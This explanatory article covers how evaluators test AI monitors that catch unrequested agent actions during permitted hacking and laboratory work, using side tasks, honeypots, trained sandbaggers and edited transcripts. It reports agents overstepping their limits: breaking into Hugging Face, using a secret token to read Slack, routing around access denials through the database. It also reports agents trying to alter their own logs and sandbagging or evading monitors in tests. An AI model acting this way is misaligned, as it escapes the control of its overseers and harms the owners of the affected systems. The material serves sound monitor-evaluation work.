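# Testing AI monitors with planted, unrequested actions in permitted cyber and biology work

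## Permitted dangerous work and unrequested actions

An AI monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reads another AI system's activity and flags behaviour that somebody should check or stop. The simplest monitors look for dangerous content, such as attack code or questions about pathogens. This method fails when a developer has given a customer permission to do dangerous work, because the requested work itself involves such content. A security firm testing a bank's defences needs working attack code, and a laboratory studying a disease may need answers that the developer withholds from the public. In these cases, the monitor has to find actions that nobody requested. Evaluators test whether it can by planting such actions in otherwise permitted work and counting how many it flags.

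### Agents and their transcripts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and run in a loop. After the user gives it a task, the model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it. A single task can run for hours with nobody watching.

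The transcript, which developers also call a trajectory, is the record of that loop. It contains the user's request, any standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service), every command and result, and the final answer. With many recent models it also includes the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts. Suppose a user asks an agent to check that a repair to a test server works. The chain of thought might contain a plan to repeat the old attack and see whether it still succeeds. The transcript would then show the command that repeats the attack, followed by the server's reply. A full-context monitor receives the inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs, so it can compare the user's request, the model's plan and what the model did.

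One weakness of the comparison is that a model's chain of thought may not mention everything that shaped its next command. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. As that trend continues, monitors that rely on such information will do worse, and they will need to get more of their evidence from the commands and their results.

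### Why vetted users get reduced safeguards

Attackers and defenders use the same techniques. To show that a software flaw matters, a tester often has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the system should prevent. AI developers block many such requests from the general public, including requests from defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for defenders across the leading models. At launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra would review code and write patches, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that it would not create even a proof-of-concept exploit.

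OpenAI's remedy is an access programme for people and organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI described an earlier form of the programme in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, where it acknowledged that its automated classifiers for suspicious activity could get in the way of security professionals. The programme is now called Daybreak, and *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes its two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models without the system-level safeguards, which are separate programs that screen traffic to and from the model. Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained for security work and trained to refuse less.

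The difference between the tiers is larger than that description suggests. OpenAI assembled an internal set of requests for exploit development, login bypasses and other advanced work. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, then the newest Red model, completed 95.0%. These figures measure how often a model complied, not how good its work was. They still show that the model's own training is the main barrier to the most dangerous requests, since removing the outer filters barely raises compliance. The gap persists in the next generation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a benchmark of remote exploitation, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. Dangerous output therefore becomes routine, and stops being informative,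 mainly in Red.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires applicants to the programme to provide additional identification and details of their professional use, and to be willing to answer further questions before and after they get access. Individual accounts have needed hardware security keys since September. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* notes that Red now also has an allowlist of network addresses, one of the safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. Under the August version of an OpenAI contract addendum, most customers must pay for third parties' losses if someone uses the customer's access credentials in breach of the terms.

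OpenAI says Daybreak includes thousands of security professionals. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to its cyber models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain that even Blue is too restrictive, because attackers can download open models and remove their guardrails. If OpenAI loosens its restrictions in response, more permitted work will look dangerous on its face.

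### Misuse by the user, deviation by the model

Vetting is meant to screen out people with bad intentions, but OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that the checks will not stop all misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second risk, that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm by taking unauthorised actions even when no user is malicious.

Misuse detection looks for users who are trying to use the model for harm. The evidence lies in their requests, the account's history and the identity behind it. OpenAI's defences against misuse are trained refusals, classifiers around the model and later investigation. Misalignment is a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what its developers or users intend. Misalignment monitoring compares the agent's actions with the user's request to check whether the agent is exceeding it. Either problem can occur without the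 other, as when an honest tester's agent exceeds its instructions or a criminal with a stolen account has an agent that follows them exactly.

The authorised scope of a task is the set of targets, actions and outputs that the user and the operator have permitted. A model-initiated deviation is an action outside that scope, or against the task's purpose, that neither the user nor an outside attacker requested. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or file and the agent obeys it, because the attacker requested the action.

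OpenAI's handling of alarms reflects the distinction. Its misalignment monitor for Astra uses classifiers to check the model's reasoning and actions, and can halt a task. In ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding agent, the user may then be asked to review the action before the agent continues. When other software calls the model directly, the task stops. Asking the user is sensible if the doubt is about the model, since the user knows best what the task was, but it would make little sense if the user were suspected of a crime.

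A content classifier, a program that sorts text by whether its subject matter is dangerous, can help with misuse. But it cannot settle whether an agent has deviated from its task when, for example, a company asks the agent to test server A, which the company owns, and report every flaw.

| | The user requested it | Nobody requested it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | The agent runs an exploit against server A. | The agent runs the same exploit against server B, which belongs to someone else. |
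| Harmless-looking action | The agent adds a flaw to the report. | The agent deletes a flaw from the report. |

The classifier separates the rows of this table, and the monitor has to separate the columns. Both upper cells contain the same exploit, so a classifier either blocks both the attack on server B and the work that the customer ordered, or permits both. The lower right cell contains nothing dangerous, since deleting a paragraph is ordinary editing. To tell the left column from the right, a monitor has to compare each action with the terms of the task. Some actions in the right column will be trivial, such as renaming a file unasked, which is one reason to grade deviations by severity, as OpenAI does.

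### Extra payloads, scope violations and sabotage

An extra payload is an unrequested addition to something the user requested. For example, a tester might ask for an exploit that proves a flaw by displaying a harmless message, and the agent delivers one that also installs a backdoor on the machine. The monitor has to detect a small addition to a file that would look alarming even without it.

A scope violation occurs when an agent acts on a target or uses a means that the user has not permitted. The attack on server B is an example. OpenAI tests for scope violations with honeypots, which are off-limits targets planted to record whether an agent attacks them. It built one of these tests after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026. The agents had hard exploit tasks to solve, and attacking the surrounding infrastructure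 offered a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

An agent sabotages a task when it works against the task's purpose while appearing to do it. For example, an agent asked to repair a flaw might supply a patch that looks sound but leaves the flaw open. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is a form of sabotage that leaves very little trace. Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to check the analysis of an approved experiment for errors. The agent could find them, but it stops early and reports that there are none. The transcript contains no forbidden command, and an honest failure could look much the same.

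OpenAI has evidence that this is a real gap. In adversarial tests that pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade the internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Those tests measured what Astra can do when told to, not how often it would do so unasked. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

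### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Suppose evaluators collect twenty transcripts of permitted exploit work. Five contain a deviation. The other fifteen are clean cases, runs of permitted work with no deviation in them. A monitor reads all twenty and flags six. A table of this kind, which sets the truth against the monitor's verdicts, is called a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
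|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Clean case | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Recall is the share of true deviations that the monitor flags, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of the monitor's flags that are true deviations, here 4 out of 6, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the monitor flags, here 2 out of 15, or 13%. (Security benchmarks use the same vocabulary for other things. The 40.3% recall that ETV Bharat gives for GPT-6 Cyber on a web-testing benchmark concerns the vulnerabilities that the model found, and has nothing to do with a monitor.)

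Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. The content classifier would flag all twenty transcripts because every one contains exploit code, giving it a recall of 100%, a precision of 25% and a false positive rate of 100%. A monitor that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero but catches nothing. False alarms can also disrupt customers' work. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

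The monitor's precision also depends on the evaluators' choice to make five cases in twenty deviant. With a smaller share of deviant cases, the same monitor would have lower precision.

### Why evaluators plant deviations

Calculating recall requires knowing about every deviation, including those the monitor missed. The evaluators in the example knew there were five, but in real use nobody knows the total.

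If a monitor reads 10,000 real runs and flags 30, and reviewers confirm 12 of those as deviations, its precision is 40%. Its recall is 80% (12 of 15) if it missed 3 deviations, but only 10% (12 of 120) if it missed 108. The flagged runs are the same in both cases. Reviewers could search the unflagged transcripts for misses, but in the first case only about one in 3,300 would contain a deviation, and they would still have to recognise it.

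As models behave better, real cases for testing monitors become even scarcer. OpenAI reports that in honeypot tests, which are built to tempt an agent out of bounds, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited services outside the approved scope in about 5.5% of runs. The rate for GPT-6 Cyber was 0.07%, and it fell to zero when the model had its deployment prompt. The improvement is welcome, but it leaves almost no cases on which to try out the monitor. OpenAI says it wants future models to be so well aligned that the monitoring never triggers, but then there would be no record to show whether the monitor worked.

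Evaluators therefore plant deviations, creating them on purpose so that they know each one is there. They can privately instruct a model to deviate, or write the deviation into a transcript. If they plant fifty and the monitor flags forty of them, its recall on that set is 80%. That figure applies only to those fifty cases. An agent following a private instruction may leave different traces from one that deviates spontaneously, so a monitor could be good at spotting instructed deviations but miss most spontaneous ones.

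## Defining the authorised scope, the labels and the clean cases

Before evaluators plant a deviation, they have to decide what counts as one. They start by writing down what the agent may do. If they wait until they have seen the monitor's output, they can explain away any awkward result, for instance by deciding that an action it missed was acceptable after all.

### Writing the scope statement

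Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". In his view, organisations are deploying agents without clearly specifying what the agents may do, so their monitors check against a vague idea of good behaviour. A vague boundary would also spoil a test, because if two evaluators disagree about whether an agent was allowed to use a password it found, they cannot tell whether a monitor was right to flag it.

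Consider a company that lets a vetted tester examine two of its servers, Elm and Oak. The tester hands the work to an agent with these terms:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Targets | Elm and Oak, and no other machine, even one that Elm or Oak can reach. |
| Actions | Scan both servers, log in with the supplied test accounts and run exploits that prove a flaw. Delete nothing, and do not use any other password. |
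| Outputs | A report of every flaw found, with proof code that only displays a message. |
| Extensions | Only the company's head of security can extend these terms, in writing, before the agent acts. |
| Anything else | The agent may take ordinary steps towards a listed action. Everything else needs an extension. |

The terms name the machines because permission to use a tool does not cover every use of it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives the example of a research agent that may inspect code but may not contact the project's maintainer. Similarly, the tester's agent has a scanner that works on any machine in the network, and only the first row limits it to two. Without the row on outputs, an evaluator would have no written basis for objecting to extra payloads or sabotage, such as a backdoor in the proof code or a flaw left out of the report.

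The row on extensions specifies whose approval counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated hacking challenges. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages. In some of those cases, its chain of thought showed that it recognised them as automated. Such a run is easy to label if the terms name an approver.

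Evaluators need to give the monitor the same terms of authorisation that they use for labelling. If they know that a third server is off limits but leave this out of the monitor's input, they can't use a miss to judge how well the monitor compares actions with permissions.

### Gaps in the terms

No set of terms covers everything. Suppose the tester's terms didn't cover other passwords, and the agent found one on Elm that opens an administrator account on Oak. Oak is a permitted target, but nobody has mentioned that account.

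If evaluators treated everything the terms do not forbid as permitted, they would label as clean much of what a monitor should catch. OpenAI attributes much of the misaligned behaviour in coding work to models that make the same assumption, and to models that are too eager to finish the task. The opposite rule, forbidding everything the terms do not permit, would make creating a temporary file a deviation.

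A workable middle course is to ask whether a reasonable customer would have expected and accepted the step. The last row of the tester's terms applies this test to ordinary steps. Using the administrator password is a harder case, because some testers would consider it a normal way to show how far an intruder could get, and others would ask first. Two people should label such cases separately, before seeing the monitor's verdict, and mark a case as unclear if they disagree.

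Some limits seem so obvious that nobody writes them down. In its honeypot test, OpenAI expects a well-aligned model to know without being told that it should not attack the equipment running the test. More explicit wording can still change what agents do. In AISI's challenges, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly. Explicit wording probably helps monitors too, because matching an action to a written ban is easier than inferring an unwritten one. Evaluators should therefore report recall separately for explicit and implicit limits.

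Permissions also change over time. Arora warns that as an agent gains access to more tools, what it can do may grow without anyone asking whether the original task still justifies it. Evaluators can date each version of the terms and judge every action by the version in force when the agent took it.

### Authorisation, effect and intent

A label could record whether the agent had permission, what its action caused or what it was trying to achieve, and these often differ. OpenAI replayed its employees' past coding tasks with Astra in a simulated environment and published four of the cases that its monitor had graded as serious. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted fake accounts added to a test workspace. When Astra was denied access the normal way, it tried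 to create the memberships directly in the database. Both users wanted the result, so a label based on effect might record a success even though nobody had approved Astra's methods.

An action's effects also depend on luck. If a firewall stops an agent from logging in to a forbidden machine, the attempt does no harm, but a monitor should catch it just as it should catch a successful login.

Intent is harder to establish. OpenAI acknowledges that actions alone may not show whether a mistake was honest or strategic, and the chain of thought does not always make this clear. The Eurasia Review article recommends separating observed behaviour from guesses about the agent's intent, and warns that an agent's fluent explanation of what it did cannot replace tool logs and network records.

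Because of these difficulties, authorisation is the better main label, with effect and apparent intent recorded in separate columns. Sabotage is an exception, because the agent's purpose may be all that separates it from an honest failure. Planting the sabotage helps, because evaluators who told an agent to overlook a flaw know why it did so.

### Who caused the action

An unauthorised action may come from the user, from the model or from a prompt injection. A US government definition published in October 2026 draws part of this distinction.

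On 16 October, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train and test AI agents. Their central term is "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.

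National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the definition of a control incident, an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it. The agencies use "near-miss" for an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

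Under this definition, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, as do those that result from a hidden behaviour somebody intentionally built into the model (a backdoor). A co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, calls this a blind spot for organisations that may end up as victims. An organisation under attack by an agent needs to respond whatever the cause. The cause matters in a monitor test because a monitor may catch a prompt injection by detecting the attacker's text, which is absent when the model itself initiates the deviation. Evaluators can address both concerns by labelling injected cases and reporting them separately.

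Evaluators need to adjust the definition before using it to label permitted work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies wrote it for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The operator usually sets the task in those organisations, but the customer sets it in a commercial service, so evaluators also need a label for actions that the user directed. If the tester tells the agent to attack a server outside the terms and the agent obeys, the case is misuse.

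The word "significant" also leaves out minor deviations, which evaluators may still want to count. Sabotage does not fit the definition well either, since an agent that deliberately writes a poor patch may not have compromised any control.

In a planted case, the agent deviates because evaluators privately told it to. It is following instructions, so on a strict reading its action is not a control incident. But the monitor never sees the private instruction, so evaluators should label the case according to the record the monitor reads. They should also note in a separate column how they produced the case, so that they can later compare instructed deviations with spontaneous ones.

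Official categories may remain too broad for a monitor test. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering splitting its main incident-response guide into two parts. One would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would put the dishonest tester and the overreaching agent in the same category.

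### Severity, actions and runs

OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Most of what it finds is low-severity behaviour, such as overstating confidence or success. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval, disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

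Level 4 has fired only as a false positive or in synthetic tests that OpenAI ran to validate the monitor. This is reassuring about the models, but it also means that OpenAI has no confirmed real cases, only synthetic ones, for checking whether the monitor recognises the kind of plan level 4 is meant to flag.

The threshold greatly affects how common deviations appear. OpenAI's replay covered 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged Astra at level 1 or 2 in 13.62% of them, or more than 7,000 tasks, but raised only 34 flags at level 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%. An evaluator who counts every level will find about 200 times as many apparent deviations as one who starts at level 3. A single recall figure for all levels would mostly measure how well a monitor catches exaggeration, and it would barely change if the monitor missed every serious case.

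Evaluators also have to choose between labelling single actions and labelling whole runs. Suppose five runs contain deviations. In one, the agent attacks a forbidden server 40 times, and the monitor flags every attempt. In each of the other four, the agent takes one forbidden action and the monitor misses it. Recall is 40 out of 44 (91%) when counted by action, but 1 out of 5 (20%) when counted by run.

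Labels for single actions suit a monitor that checks each step before the agent takes it. The Indian Express describes one such monitor from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Labels for whole runs suit a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, and they can capture a deviation that no single step reveals. Arora mentions slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to set off an alarm. He also mentions coordination among several agents, which may be visible only across the whole group, so testing for it would need labels for groups of runs.

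If evaluators mark every deviating action, they can use those marks to label the whole run and calculate recall per action and per run. They can also see whether a flag came early enough to prevent any of those actions. OpenAI's monitor for customers reviews actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it.

### Final states, model judges and people

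Labels are easiest to produce from the final state of the system. OpenAI's honeypot test, for example, places a secret string, called a flag, outside the authorised target. If an agent has extracted the flag, evaluators know that it went out of bounds, whatever reasons it gave. But checking the final state misses failed attempts and actions that the agent later reversed, and it can't show whether the customer had approved the action.

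Evaluators who rely on logs need to keep them out of the agent's reach. Arora cites the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to which about a fifth of the agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. A log kept by the server the agent contacts is safer than one on the agent's machine.

A model judge can apply the written rules to whole transcripts across tens of thousands of runs. OpenAI used its monitor this way for the replayed tasks, judging misalignment from the chain of thought. Relying on the chain of thought complicates comparisons between models. Astra received 53% fewer flags at level 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra's behaviour improved. But Astra's chain of thought is less incriminating than Sol's, so part of the drop may reflect weaker evidence rather than better behaviour.

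Circular labelling is another risk. If a monitor's own verdicts serve as the labels in its test, its score will be perfect and meaningless. A judge built on a closely related model may share the monitor's blind spots and inflate the score less visibly. National Law Review reports that, for incident investigations, the US agencies recommend verifying key facts with humans and cross-checking them with models from outside the originating model's family. The same precaution makes sense for labels.

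The alerts that OpenAI's customers receive cannot serve as labels either, and a label has to come from comparing the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag means somebody should check what the agent did, and does not prove that the user broke a rule or that the agent disobeyed. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and developers should treat the category on an alert as a concern to investigate. When the monitor stops a task, OpenAI advises developers to show the available information to the person responsible, who should make that comparison.

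Human reviewers can check evidence outside the transcript, for example by reading a contract or calling the customer. But they are slow and make mistakes. METR lists a reviewer wrongly clearing an action as one way its own monitor could fail. A sensible approach is to check the final state wherever a deviation leaves a trace and use a model judge for the other cases. Human reviewers can then settle disagreements and recheck a random sample of the cases where everyone agreed.

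### Five runs on Elm and Oak

The tester's agent might produce the following runs under the terms set out earlier:

| Run | What happens | Cause | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent exploits a flaw on Elm, takes full control of the server and displays the agreed message. | User | Clean |
| 2 | A file on Elm contains hidden text telling the agent to send its findings to an outside address. The agent sends them. | Injected instruction | Unauthorised, but not model-initiated |
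| 3 | The agent mistypes Oak's address and scans a neighbouring machine. It notices, stops and tells the tester. | Model | Deviation, low severity, apparent mistake |
| 4 | The agent logs in to a third server, Ash, at 10:00. It asks for permission at 10:05, and the head of security grants it at 10:20. | Model | Deviation until 10:20, authorised afterwards |
| 5 | The scan results show a flaw on Oak that is missing from the report. The chain of thought does not mention it. | Unclear | Unclear |

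Run 1 contains the most dangerous technique and is the only clean case. A monitor that flags run 2 is working as intended, so evaluators should not count that flag as a false positive. They should also leave run 2 out of the recall figure for model-initiated deviations.

The mistake in run 3 does not count as clean, because the owner of the neighbouring machine would want to know about the scan. Some evaluators would prefer to treat it as clean since the agent did not mean to leave its scope, but the low severity grade allows readers to set it aside. The incident probably does not meet the US agencies' definition, because a brief scan that the agent stops and reports is hardly significant. If the wrong address had come from the tester's own list, the cause would be different, because the agent would have scanned the machine that the user told it to scan.

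In run 4, the approval does not cover the first login to Ash, at 10:00, because the terms require an extension before the agent acts. Someone checking the system that evening would find both the login and a valid approval for Ash, and might see nothing wrong unless they compared the times and saw that the login came first. A monitor that flags the first login is correct, while one that flags only the agent's work on Ash after 10:20 has raised a false alarm and missed the deviation.

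Evaluators would know that the omission in run 5 was sabotage if they had planted it, but in a run from real use they may never find out. They can leave unclear runs out of the main figures, report how many there are, and calculate the results twice more, once counting them all as deviations and once as clean cases. If the monitor does well in one calculation and poorly in the other, the evaluators need better evidence about those runs before drawing a conclusion.

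### Clean cases that look alarming

Easy clean cases make a monitor look better than it is. If evaluators choose runs in which an agent corrects spelling, even a crude content filter will raise few false alarms. A useful set includes exploits, password tests and an approved laboratory's questions about pathogens, all permitted by the task.

Figures from Snowflake, a cloud data company, suggest how often legitimate work can set off a detector. Snowflake is developing a product that looks for dangerous activity in the records of AI agents, and it tried the detector on its own internal data. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged:

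| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision on this set was therefore 3.4%, and it would reach only 8.0% if every unresolved session turned out to be a true detection.

These figures come from the vendor, Snowflake, which aimed the detector at a somewhat different problem, misuse by users, and does not present it as a general detector of misalignment. The confirmed cases did include agents that had exceeded the apparent scope of a request, but Snowflake does not say how many. It also cautions that the results do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard. Recall cannot be calculated from the results because the review covered only flagged sessions.

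Snowflake's description of the authorised work is the most useful part for someone building a test. The work included defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, optimisation code and analysis of telemetry (data that systems automatically record about their own operation). Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context. To clear a session, reviewers had to look at the original request, the agent's actions, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

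False alarms of this kind make good clean cases once reviewers have confirmed them. But a set of only one detector's false alarms would be unfairly hard for that detector and might be easy for another. Evaluators should add a random sample of ordinary permitted work and report the false positive rate for each group.

The order of an agent's actions can look as suspicious as the actions themselves. Arora argues that a monitor should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is refused and then tries a different way in. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent that did this on the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. But trying another way is sometimes the right response. In Codex's Auto-review feature, a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. When OpenAI tested how agents react to such a block, it counted looking for a safer alternative as acceptable, and retrying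 a similar command or exploiting a badly configured Auto-review as a failure. The clean cases should therefore include agents that are refused and then take a permitted route. A test for sandbagging also needs clean cases in which the agent searched hard and found nothing.

Evaluators cannot assume that unchecked runs are clean. At the rates in OpenAI's replay, 1,000 of Astra's runs would include about 137 with a flag at some level. Some of those flags may be wrong, but if evaluators labelled every run as clean, a correct flag on a minor deviation would count as a false positive. Using the monitor under test to remove such runs would also remove its false positives before anyone counted them.

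### The swap test

Even with good clean cases, deviant runs may differ from permitted ones in ways unrelated to permission, such as being longer or containing more exploit code. A swap test removes most of these differences by placing the same action in two transcripts, one in which the user requested it and one in which nobody did. In the tester's case, the agent could run the same exploit against Ash in both transcripts, with Ash on the list of targets in only one.

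Suppose evaluators prepare 100 such pairs and a monitor flags 90 of the unrequested versions, a recall of 90%. If the monitor also flags 60 of the requested versions, it is reacting largely to dangerous content.

The monitor judges a pair correctly only when it flags the unrequested version and passes the requested one. It flagged 90 unrequested versions and passed 10, so at least 50 of the 60 requested versions it flagged belong to pairs in which it flagged both. It therefore flagged both versions in 50 to 60 pairs, which leaves 30 to 40 pairs judged correctly. Tossing a coin for each transcript would get about 25 pairs right. If the monitor had instead flagged 90 unrequested versions and only 5 requested ones, it would have judged 85 to 90 pairs correctly.

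Evaluators should make each pair by editing the request in a finished transcript. If they changed the terms and ran the agent again, it might behave differently, and the two versions would no longer contain the same action. Editing can leave contradictions, so somebody has to read both versions through. For example, an agent with permission to attack Ash would not write that Ash is off the list but worth trying anyway. If that remark is cut from the permitted version but left in the unrequested one, a monitor can catch the deviation by reading the remark, without comparing the action with the terms. Running the pairs with and without the chain of thought shows how much the monitor depends on such remarks.

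Evaluators can also vary the request while keeping a harmless-looking action the same. For example, an agent working for a biology laboratory might exclude a sample from an analysis in both versions of a task. In only one version has the scientist asked it to, because the measurement was faulty. A monitor that checks mainly for dangerous content will probably flag neither version, so its false positive rate and recall on these pairs will both be close to zero.

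## Planting deviations in permitted tasks

Once evaluators have written the terms and agreed on the labels, they need runs that contain deviations. They can instruct, tempt or train a live agent to deviate, or write the deviation into the record themselves. An attack policy is the model, prompt or procedure that produces the deviations.

### Private side-task instructions

In the most direct method, evaluators give an agent a permitted main task, then send it a private message with a second objective, the side task, to complete without drawing attention. They record the run, remove the private message from the transcript and give the monitor the rest.

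In the tester's case, the main task might be to prove that Elm has a flaw by running code that displays a line of text. The private message contains an instruction to make the same code also leave an empty file on the server. The harmless file stands in for an extra payload. After the run, the evaluators check Elm for the file.

In June 2025, the AI developer Anthropic introduced *SHADE-Arena*, an early paired design that matched 17 harmless main tasks with secret harmful side tasks and automatically checked whether the agent had completed each one. METR built a smaller prototype, SHUSHCAST, in January 2026. Its six main tasks range from a two-minute Wikipedia search to a machine-learning exercise that takes a person hours. Its nine side tasks would take a person ten seconds to two hours, and include copying a line of text into a file, solving a maths puzzle and installing a software package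 with a known serious vulnerability.

METR gave its monitors the main task, the transcript and instructions to look for work on anything else. They were not to flag behaviour that the main task required, even if it involved hacking. Each monitor gave a probability that the agent had strayed from the main task. METR then set the flagging threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs without a side task.

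The catch rates below are averages across the monitors and cover only runs in which the agent completed its side task. They include corrections that METR made in July 2026.

| Agent | Monitor cannot see the reasoning | Monitor sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% (summaries only) |

The rows are not directly comparable because they cover different sets of runs. The averages combine weak monitors with strong ones, so they are a poor measure of the best monitor available. Individual results are also noisy, because with 120 clean runs, a 5% false positive rate means about six of them determine the threshold.

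Private instructions take little work because evaluators can reuse one side task across many runs. Their main drawback is that the agent is following orders, often clumsily. METR found that agents commonly acted very suspiciously or discussed the side task openly, and that only a small minority of runs included a sophisticated attempt to hide it. Recall on such runs may therefore overstate how well a monitor would detect an agent that was good at hiding.

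### Honeypots

Evaluators who use a honeypot don't need a private instruction. In the tester's case, they could make the off-limits server Ash reachable from Elm and put a file there that seems to contain Oak's passwords. If the agent logs in to Ash, Ash's log records a scope violation.

Deviations of this kind are spontaneous, but evaluators may struggle to collect enough of them. Collecting 50 would take about 71,000 runs at the 0.07% rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Cyber, compared with about 90 runs at the 56% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in a different honeypot test. If evaluators use the worse-behaved model, they learn how well the monitor catches that model's deviations, which may differ from those of the model their customers use.

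Models may also recognise the trap. In a November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor report on a comparison of 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a honeypot. If the agents that notice the trap avoid it, the remaining deviations come from agents that didn't notice it.

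A honeypot records only an agent's interactions with it. An agent that ignores Ash may still have left a flaw out of its report, so evaluators can't assume that every run that avoids the honeypot is free of deviations.

### Models trained to deviate

Evaluators can also fine-tune a copy of a model, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want until it deviates without any instruction. They then give it permitted tasks. The transcripts contain no private message, so the copy cannot quote one in its chain of thought.

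Training a copy of the model works well for planting deliberate underperformance. For example, evaluators might train the copy to stop searching early whenever it examines Oak. A single missed flaw could still be an ordinary mistake, so they have to compare success rates. If the original model finds a certain flaw in 18 of 20 attempts and the trained copy finds it in only 2 of 20, the training explains most of the copy's 18 misses, but about two might have happened anyway, since the original also missed the flaw twice.

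Training an agent to deviate requires examples, computing power and a model that the evaluators can alter. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe trying to fine-tune a monitor on examples of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's overseers do not share. The leading developers' fine-tuning services rejected the data, so the researchers used an open model. Evaluators training a deviating agent would probably have the same problem.

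The training examples can also make the copy's deviations too uniform. If every example ends the search after the same command, the copy will probably learn to do the same, and a monitor developed on its runs may learn to look for that command. But training might also produce agents that are harder to catch than instructed ones. METR had not trained its agents for the two-task setup and thinks better preparation could substantially improve their performance.

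### Edited transcripts

Evaluators can alter a finished clean run instead of making an agent misbehave. To plant sabotage in the tester's task, they could delete a flaw on Oak from the final report but leave it in the scan results. They would know exactly where the deviation is, and the original run would serve as a clean case.

A model can make such edits in bulk. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) describes tests on 2,904 transcripts, built by inserting failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into coding sessions. Apollo, which is developing a monitor for coding agents, asked models to grade the severity of each failure. In a related post, Apollo acknowledges that this kind of test may be circular because the monitors used the same rubric that had helped set the correct grades.

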